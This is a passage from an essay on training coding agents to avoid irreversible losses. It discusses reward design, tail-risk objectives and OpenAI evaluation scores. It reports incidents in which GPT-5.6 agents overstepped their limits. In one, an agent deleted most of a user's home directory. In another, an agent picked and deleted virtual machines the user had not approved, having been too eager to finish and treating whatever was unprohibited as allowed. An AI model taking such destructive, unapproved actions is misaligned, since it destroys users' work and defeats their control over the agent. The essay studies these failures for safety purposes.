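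If the trainer subtracts a group's mean reward, as GRPO does, a bonus for leaving the edits alone has the same effect as a penalty of the same size for reverting them. The inaction trap therefore still applies, and the rest of the reward has to encourage the agent to finish the work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes training an earlier model, GPT-5-Codex, on real coding tasks in which it ran tests until they passed. Having to pass tests gives the agent a good reason to keep working, but tests usually won't detect the loss of a file that they don't use.

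OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a second kind of training, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long run while preserving the work of a simulated user. The table gives the results of OpenAI's tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
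| Preserves user's work when undoing its own | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Undoes its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score on the first test and the worst scores on the other two. This is probably because an agent can protect a user's edits by leaving them alone, but it has to remember who changed what to undo its own changes. Training against one way of losing data evidently didn't protect against another. The second kind of training helped considerably, but GPT-5.4 still failed to preserve the user's work in nearly half of those tests.

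These tests use deliberately difficult situations, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Still, Zvi points out in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that a score of 88% means the model failed to avoid a destructive action in 12% of test cases.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 to follow written policies on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer. One policy covers high-risk actions on the whole platform, and developers can supply their own. The model scored 1.00 on financial transactions and 0.94 on general confirmations. This approach is more flexible than training a fixed rule into the model because OpenAI can change a written policy quickly if it finds a problem.

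For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI emphasises protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or misalignment. It also isolated the model more strictly during development, which limits the damage an agent can do regardless of its training objective.

### The GPT-5.6 deletions

In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the agent was doing a clean-up task in a high-autonomy mode of Codex. A sub-agent assigned to review the work misread the variable $HOME, which stores the path to the user's home directory, and ran a command to delete the directory. Shumer stopped the command before it finished.

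Willison (2026) quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI that explains the cause. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions mostly happened when users gave Codex full access to the computer, with the sandbox switched off and without enabling "auto review", which checks for high-risk actions and rejects them. The model tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary folder, made a mistake and deleted the real home directory.

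So the product had safeguards that might have prevented the loss, but they weren't active in most of these cases. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux said that such incidents were extremely rare and that OpenAI didn't want the model to behave this way even without the safeguards. He announced new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer settings and further checks in the software around the model. A news digest, *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*, reports that OpenAI also added safety training with reinforcement learning, but it is a weak source for this.

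A second case comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as described in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. A user approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped active processes there and forcibly deleted coding workspaces, which may have contained unsaved work.

In this case the user had approved a deletion, but of different machines. A rule that checks only whether the user confirmed a deletion would miss the mistake, much as the rules in EffectWorld missed deletions of the wrong calendar event. Comparing the machines before and after the run would catch it.

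*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), citing the system card, puts the rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's internal simulation at 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be an increase from about one case in 33,000 to one in 5,300. Vaughan also quotes the card's explanation that the model was too eager to finish tasks and treated anything the user hadn't clearly prohibited as allowed.

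Training that rewards finished tasks but penalises exceeding instructions too lightly could produce that kind of eagerness. But it isn't clear from the published accounts whether this was the cause, or whether OpenAI maximised an average reward or something else. A tail objective might not have prevented the loss of Shumer's files either. If deleting the home directory in a disposable training container didn't affect the tests, it wouldn't have lowered the reward, and a tail objective would have had no loss to weight more heavily.

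### Where practice departs from the theory

Koa, SENTINEL and MOSAIC don't train on the tail of irreversible losses. The other work on language-model agents described earlier comes close: RLVP penalises individual commands, GPAGENTBENCH-2K limits the average cost of medical errors, and TAS applies a tail measure to agents already in use. A company could be training with a tail objective without publishing it. OpenAI's cards, for example, describe what the trainer rewards but not how it combines rewards across runs.

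Replacing the average with CVaR would do little for Koa or SENTINEL unless the rewards changed too. If unanswered questions and wrongly cancelled orders both score 0, neither CVaR nor the average distinguishes them. CVaR would mainly reward solving harder tasks, if it gave any signal at all.

The financial experiments with extreme value theory avoided this problem because every loss in a simulated market has a size. A simulated shop could measure losses in a similar way. SENTINEL's database check already compares the final state with the required one, so a trainer could add up the value of the orders the agent wrongly changed instead of returning a single 0. Someone would have to put a price on a wrongly deleted address or a lost order history, but many of the shop's losses already have a price.

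Small sample sizes are another obstacle. SENTINEL trains on 128 runs per batch, far fewer than the number of simulated losses used for each update in the extreme-value tests. The group estimate of the CVaR gradient would always be zero when α is 12.5% or less for SENTINEL's groups of eight, or 25% or less for MOSAIC's groups of four.

Even a whole batch is far too small to reliably include harms as rare as those Vaughan cites. If 0.019% is a share of runs, one such run would appear in every 41 of SENTINEL's batches on average. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 526,000 runs. A large company can collect that many from its own internal use, but it would still need to recreate the dangerous situations in training to learn much from them.

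Resets also hide lasting losses. Each SENTINEL task starts from its own database state, so damage from one task doesn't carry over to the next. Koa's training covers a slightly longer period, because it includes a check on whether the agent uses a withheld tool correctly at a later turn. OpenAI's long runs with a simulated user cover more, because the agent has to deal with changes it made much earlier. The owner of a deleted home directory may discover new losses for months, but all these runs end before anyone needs the missing data.

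The published results are mostly averages over tasks. Suppose two shop agents each succeed in 75% of attempts at every task. One fails by giving up, and the other by sending refunds to the wrong customers. Their Pass^1, Pass^2 and Pass^3 scores would be identical. Two other figures would distinguish them: the share of runs that made a wrong change and the average loss in the worst 1% of runs. SENTINEL's database could supply both. OpenAI's rate of destructive behaviour is more informative than task success because it counts rare harms separately, but it doesn't show how much each incident destroyed.
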